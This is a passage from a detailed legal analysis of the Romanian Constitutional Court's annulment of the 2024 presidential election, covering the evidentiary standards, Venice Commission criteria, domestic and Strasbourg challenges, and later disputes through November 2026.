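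Proof would require evidence linking the unlawful posts to votes. Researchers could ask voters when they decided and what influenced them, use TikTok's records to establish who saw paid or unlabelled posts before 24 November, and compare those voters with similar people who did not see them. They would also have to separate the effect of those posts from the effects of Georgescu's own appeal and the enthusiasm of unpaid supporters. The judges cited no such study.

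According to Rachieru, the presidency argues that the Court only had to establish a significant distortion of the electoral process, and that the effect on the vote was evident because Georgescu had 3% in the polls two weeks before the election and won 23%. This effect is plausible, since he finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of third place, about a fifth of his 20-point rise. If unlawful promotion produced that much of the rise, it put him in the run-off.

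But the cause cannot be inferred from the rise alone. The SRI put Georgescu at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, so more than half of the increase came in the last few days, unless pollsters had missed existing support. Late deciders, anger at the governing parties and lawful videos could all have contributed. The interior ministry's analysts had seen no artificial amplification on TikTok before election day.

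The law requires only that fraud be "liable to modify" the result, which is a lower standard than proof that it did. The judges could have argued that promotion on this scale was likely to have moved a few hundred thousand votes. They found that it had distorted the voters' will, but they did not compare its likely effect with the margins.

Ragone distinguishes legal systems in which a court can annul an election only if it finds that breaches affected the outcome from mixed systems, in which very serious breaches can be enough even if their effect is unclear. Parliament chose the outcome requirement in Article 52, but the judges in effect applied the mixed standard in Ruling 32.

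### The Venice Commission's conditions

On 27 January 2025, the Venice Commission published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*, which set out general standards for such cases. The president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had requested the report. The rapporteurs stressed that it was not for them to examine the facts of the Romanian case or the Court's decision. APADOR, a Romanian human-rights group, interprets the report in its article *Venice Commission* as showing that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The Commission did not reach that conclusion, but readers can compare its conditions with the text of Ruling 32.

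| Condition | Ruling 32 |
|---|---|
| Annulment is a last resort, for very exceptional circumstances | The judges described grave breaches but did not discuss milder measures |
| The law clearly regulates any power to act of the court's own motion | Article 146(f) is general, and Article 52 covers only applications |
| The irregularities may have affected the outcome | The judges found a distorted vote but did not discuss the margins |
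| The court states the violations and the evidence clearly | The judges listed the violations but cited the notes only as a whole |
| The decision does not rest solely on classified information | The notes were public, but the material behind them stayed secret |
| A high judicial body can review the decision of an electoral body | The Court decided alone, and nobody could appeal |

Of the conditions, the Court comes closest to meeting the one on secret evidence, reported in Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025). Anyone could read the published notes and see what the judges had relied on, but could not check whether the intelligence services were right.

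Ragone adds that, in the Commission's view, a court that acts on its own initiative must give especially thorough reasons, since no applicant carries the burden of proof. She finds that the judges did not meet this standard. The Commission's recommendations on online campaigning support the Court's decision more. It wants states to apply campaign-finance rules to social media and to require labels on online electoral advertising, and the judges found that Georgescu's campaign had broken these rules.

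Scholars tend to disagree about how much weight to give the emergency. Selejan-Gutan called the decision extreme and deeply concerning, but thought that gaps in the law had forced the judges to interpret it. Roghină (2025), in *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election*, sees the ruling as both a defence of democracy in line with European standards and a decision that arguably went beyond the law, with brief reasons and no procedural safeguards. Ragone accepts that the distortion of voters' will was serious, but argues that authorities should have dealt with the campaign before people voted. She writes that by intervening afterwards, the Court may have damaged the democratic trust it wanted to protect.

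### The dispute of November 2026

The argument intensified again around the second anniversary of the first round, when the nationalist party AUR presented a report of more than 430 pages on the annulment on 23 November 2026. Laura Gherasim, an AUR deputy who chairs the Chamber of Deputies' committee on abuses, coordinated the document, which the party calls a parliamentary report. It was compiled without access to classified material, using official documents, the published notes and the Court's case law.

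AUR argues that the Court had no power to annul the whole election or to open the case on its own initiative, and that Ruling 32 contradicts Ruling 31. The presidency replied the next day that none of this was new, and that most of the answers were in Ruling 32 and in a February 2025 interview with Marian Enache, then the Court's president.

The presidency admitted that the evidence was incomplete and that electoral law had left gaps in the right of defence, according to Pușcaș (2026) in *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024*. It also said that the Court had not based the annulment on foreign interference. Dan repeated this on 27 November, saying that Russian influence had not been the legal reason, as Nitu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*.

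The text of Ruling 32 supports them, although in January 2025 the Venice Commission had thought that the Court also appeared to see an outside attack on Romania's sovereignty. Its rapporteurs inferred this from the judges' reference to sovereignty and use of a note from the foreign intelligence service, but acknowledged that the judges had not explicitly mentioned external influence.

Gherasim replied that the presidency had confused the Court's reasons for annulling the election with its legal power to do so. In AUR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), she wrote that the presidency's answer confirmed her main conclusion that the Court had no evidence of fraud that would have changed the order of candidates for the run-off. The presidency had not conceded this. It had said that the effect on the vote was evident, but had offered the poll figures as its proof.

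Dan had promised his own report on the annulment but had not released it by 24 November 2026. AUR said it was a year and a half late.

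## Attempts to overturn the ruling in Romania and at Strasbourg

Romanian law makes the Constitutional Court's rulings binding on everyone, and the judges declared Ruling 32 final. Anyone who wanted to restore the December run-off therefore had to find something else that an ordinary court could review. Georgescu and his supporters first challenged the election officials' orders, then the intelligence notes. In April 2025, a voter contested Ruling 32 itself, arguing that it was not a court ruling.

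### Georgescu's lawsuits

Georgescu first sued at the Bucharest Court of Appeal, together with the Coalition for the Defense of the Rule of Law. According to Agerpres' *Bucharest Court of Appeal rejects Calin Georgescu's case on annulment of presidential* (2024), the defendants included the Central Electoral Bureau, the government, the Constitutional Court, the SRI, Iohannis and Lasconi, who had herself condemned the annulment. The claimants mainly wanted the court to cancel the Bureau's two decisions to stop the voting and close the electoral offices.

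The court rejected the case on 31 December 2024. The High Court of Cassation and Justice, Romania's highest ordinary court, dismissed the appeal on 17 January 2025. Vialko's *Georgescu loses court battle to overturn Romania's presidential election results* reports the reasoning that the Bureau had only carried out Ruling 32, which was final and binding. On that reasoning, the judges could not review whether Ruling 32 was right, so Moldova 1's *Romanian high court rejects Georgescu’s appeal on election annulment* goes too far in describing the lower court as having upheld the annulment.

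In another case, APALP, an association for the defence of public liberties, challenged the evidence by asking the Bucharest court to suspend the effects of the declassified notes. The High Court rejected Georgescu's appeal in that case in late February 2025, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s High Court strikes down Călin Georgescu's appeal to resume 2024 presidential* (2025). Even if he had won, Ruling 32 would probably have remained in force, because the notes had informed the Constitutional Court but contained no orders.

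### The Ploiești judgment

*Romania's High Court rejects appeal to resume annulled presidential elections* (Ernst, 2025) reports that Romanian courts received almost 150 requests in April 2025 to overturn the annulment. Lăcrămioara Axinte, a retired judge, organised the campaign on TikTok with backing from Georgescu's supporters. The campaign needed only one court to agree, and on 24 April the Court of Appeal in Ploiești, a city north of Bucharest, ruled in its favour.

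The claimant, a voter named Gheorghița Popescu, relied on a Romanian law that lets people ask a court to annul an administrative act. This is a measure that a public authority issues to carry out a law and that creates, changes or ends legal relations. She argued that Ruling 32 qualified because the Constitutional Court is a public authority and had been applying the presidential election law. She accepted that it acts as a court when it reviews legislation, because it then notifies the parties and hears a prosecutor. It had done neither on 6 December. Scholars had criticised the lack of a hearing as a flaw in the ruling, and Popescu used it as proof that the judges had not been acting as a court.

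Judge Alexandru Vasile agreed. His judgment, Curtea de Apel Ploiești's *Sentinţa nr. 135* (2025), distinguishes the Constitutional Court's "decisions" from its "rulings". Article 147 of the constitution makes decisions generally binding, in a paragraph that follows others about laws and treaties. Vasile concluded that this paragraph covers only the review of legislation, treaties and parliamentary rules, whereas the court had annulled the election by a ruling under Article 146(f). The law on the Constitutional Court makes both binding on everyone, but he held that the constitution took precedence.

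This is the weakest step in his reasoning. The constitution does not specify whether rulings are binding, but parliament can still make them so. Even if a ruling lacks general binding force, a regional court does not necessarily have the power to review it. The Constitutional Court also confirms presidential election results by rulings under Article 146(f), so on Vasile's view a voter could ask a court of appeal to undo any president's election.

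Vasile was more persuasive on the power to annul. The law on the Constitutional Court requires written, reasoned applications and lists the exceptions in which the judges may act on their own initiative, such as proposals to revise the constitution. The list does not include presidential elections. Lawyers usually treat such a list as complete, so anyone defending Ruling 32 has to find the power in the constitution itself. Vasile also held that the judges had missed the deadline in Article 52 and were bound by Ruling 31, in which they had validated the first round.

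He read the fraud test in Article 52 narrowly, as covering fraud in the voting and the establishment of results but not an unlawful campaign. The Constitutional Court's broader definition of fraud dates from 2009.

Vasile annulled Ruling 32 and suspended it until a final decision in the case. To suspend an act, a judge must find a risk of material loss or of serious disruption to a public authority. He found that Popescu had shown no material loss, but that annulling the election had disrupted the presidency by weakening Romania's representation abroad. He mentioned that the Economist Intelligence Unit had downgraded Romania from a "flawed democracy" to a "hybrid regime" in its 2024 democracy index. A prosecutor had asked him to reject both requests. The Constitutional Court had filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing.

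Vasile suspended and annulled Ruling 32 and awarded Popescu 70 lei (about €14) in costs. Press reports said that he had ordered the election to resume with the run-off, but the orders at the end of his judgment do not include this. He gave no instructions about the rerun, which was ten days away. The Central Electoral Bureau announced the same evening that the rerun would go ahead as planned, according to The Guardian's *‘Legal chaos’ as Romanian court rules against annulment of presidential vote* (2025).

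The High Court permanently overturned the judgment a day later, on 25 April, after the Constitutional Court objected. It held that the Ploiești court had no jurisdiction over the Constitutional Court's rulings and did not address Vasile's reasons (Ernst, 2025, *Romania's High Court rejects again calls for resumption of scrapped presidential elections*). The decision meant that, in practice, nobody in Romania could review Ruling 32, but it left open whether the Constitutional Court had been entitled to annul the election.

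Opponents of the annulment have since turned to prosecutors. *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal în legătură cu* (Marin, 2026) reports that the Prosecutor General's office opened a criminal file in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints. The file concerns alleged acts and names no suspect. *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Antipa, 2026) reports that AUR also made requests to the Prosecutor General and parliament when it presented its report on the annulment in November 2026. Prosecutors cannot reinstate the cancelled run-off, even if they find that someone committed a crime.

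### Georgescu's case at Strasbourg

Georgescu also complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. He applied on 16 December 2024, while his first Romanian lawsuit was still under way.

Georgescu asked the Strasbourg Court for interim measures before it decided his case. According to PILA's *ECtHR unanimously rules not to impose any interim measures in case concerning*, a summary from an Irish public-interest law group, he asked it to suspend Ruling 32 and make Romania hold the run-off on the basis of the first-round result. The Court grants interim measures only in exceptional cases, where someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. In January 2025 the judges unanimously found that his request did not meet that test.

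Three judges considered the application itself on 11 February and unanimously declared it inadmissible, meaning that the complaints did not qualify for a judgment on whether Romania had violated the Convention. They made the decision public on 6 March.

Georgescu mainly complained that the annulment had violated his right to free elections. He called it unlawful, disproportionate and based on unsubstantiated accusations. But Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 requires states to hold free elections for "the choice of the legislature". The European Court of Human Rights explained that this clause can apply to a head of state only if the office amounts to part of the legislature. The office might qualify if the president could initiate and adopt laws, had wide powers to control their passage, or could censure the main law-making bodies. The court set out this test in a Macedonian case in 2004 and has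 never found that a president met it.

Romania's president has far too little power over lawmaking to count as a legislature. The constitution names parliament as the country's only law-making authority, and parliament may pass a law unchanged after the president sends it back. Presidential decrees cannot override legislation. The president may also call a referendum on a matter of national interest, but under the Constitutional Court's case law the result has only political effect. The Strasbourg judges saw these powers as checks and balances common in Europe.

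Georgescu also complained that he had been unable to answer the accusations against him. The judges found that the fair-trial guarantee in Article 6 did not apply, because it covers only criminal charges and disputes about "civil rights and obligations". They classed the right to stand for president as a political right, as the Strasbourg court had in similar cases from France in 1997 and Azerbaijan in 2004. They added that the Constitutional Court had not decided any criminal charge against him. His Article 13 complaint, that he had no remedy, also failed because that article applies only to people with an arguable claim under another part of the Convention.

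His complaint about freedom of expression and association failed because the judges found that he had offered no factual or legal arguments for his claim that the ruling party had interfered politically. They declined to guess at what he meant, especially as he had a lawyer. They also pointed out that he had run as an independent, which made his reference to political association hard to follow. A better-argued complaint about expression might have received a fuller answer, but it would still have met an obstacle, because the judges considered that they had already dealt with his inability to take part in the election under the election clause.

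The Strasbourg Court did not judge whether the election had been fair or the annulment lawful. The European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), which its staff published the day after the decision, states that the judges "neither agreed nor disagreed" with the Constitutional Court. The *Q&A* is less reliable on the fair-trial complaint, which it says failed because the case "did not concern a trial". The judges rejected that complaint because the rights at stake were political and Georgescu faced no criminal charge. He could not appeal because inadmissibility decisions are final.

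Critics can reasonably object that a court could cancel a presidential election for poor reasons and neither the candidates nor the voters could rely on the Convention's election clause. This gap is widest where a president has great political influence but little formal power over legislation. However, the states that drafted the protocol chose the word "legislature", and the Strasbourg Court had already applied that limit in cases from Macedonia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. To rule for Georgescu, the judges would have had to depart from those decisions for a president with few law-making powers. Member states could extend the clause to presidential elections by amending the text.

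Lasconi, or a voter whose ballot was cancelled, would face the same obstacle if they complained under that clause. Georgescu was excluded from the rerun five days after the Strasbourg decision, and he would also face this obstacle if he used the clause to challenge that exclusion.

### Georgescu's exclusion from the rerun

Ruling 32 required candidates to register again but did not bar anyone. Georgescu registered, and he was leading the polls with about 40%. On 9 March 2025 the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy, citing Ruling 32. It reasoned that the Court had annulled the first election because of his breaches and that he could not be considered fit to stand in the repeat.

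The Constitutional Court unanimously rejected Georgescu's challenge on 11 March. JURIST's *Romania court upholds decision barring presidential candidate Georgescu from upcoming election* (2025) attributes the rejection to his failure to meet a constitutional duty to uphold democracy. The Court had already excluded Diana Șoșoacă on similar grounds in October 2024.

The use of Ruling 32 against him is harder to defend. The judges had made their findings in December without hearing from him or asking how much he knew about what others had done. Three months later, the Bureau used those findings as grounds to keep him off the ballot, although no criminal court had convicted him of anything.

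### The requests to annul the May 2025 election

Two losing candidates then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the rerun. Sebastian Popescu challenged the first round of 4 May, using arguments that in places closely followed Ruling 32. For example, he claimed that promotion of five leading candidates had reduced everyone else's exposure "in direct proportion", the phrase the judges had used about Georgescu. The court unanimously rejected his request on 9 May, in the ruling that also restated the definition of fraud.

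| Popescu's complaint | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
| Broadcasters favoured some candidates | Too late; candidates must complain during the campaign |
| Misleading use of polls pushed people to vote tactically | A matter for the authorities that enforce the rules on polls |
| Coordinated TikTok comments faked popularity | No evidence |
| Dead people remained on the electoral rolls | No evidence |
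| Lasconi's campaign was diverted to help Nicușor Dan | Separate incidents that could not have changed the result |
| The Central Electoral Bureau censored online content | A matter for the Bucharest Court of Appeal |
| Parties broke data-protection law | A matter for the data-protection authority |

The judges saw the evidence as the main difference from December, when they had the intelligence notes. Popescu brought nothing comparable. But a candidate cannot order an intelligence service to investigate or to declassify its findings. If a challenge needs official notes to succeed, the outcome depends largely on whether the president decides to publish them.

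Several of the other answers are hard to reconcile with Ruling 32. In that December decision, the judges examined campaign conduct after the campaign had ended and ruled on spending and labelling, which other authorities normally police. Judge Elena-Simina Tănăsescu, who had joined the unanimous annulment, agreed with rejecting Popescu's request but would have declared it inadmissible. In her view, nearly all the reasons given amounted to lateness or lack of jurisdiction.

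George Simion, who had lost the run-off on 18 May, alleged interference by France and Moldova and vote-buying in Moldova. He said his reasons were the same as the Court's in December (Ernst, 2025, *Romania's Constitutional Court rejects request to annul presidential election*). But the judges had not based that decision, Ruling 32, on interference by a foreign state. Under Article 52 he also had to show fraud capable of changing the winner, and Dan had beaten him by about seven percentage points.

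The Court unanimously rejected George Simion's request to annul the election as unfounded on 22 May. Its announcement gave no further explanation, leaving the reasoning to the published ruling (Marica, 2025, *Romania’s Constitutional Court rejects George Simion’s request to annul presidential election*). Independent observers had described the election as well organised (Ilie, 2025, *Romanian top court rejects challenge to annul presidential election*). Simion accused the judges of "continuing the coup". They validated Dan's victory the same day.
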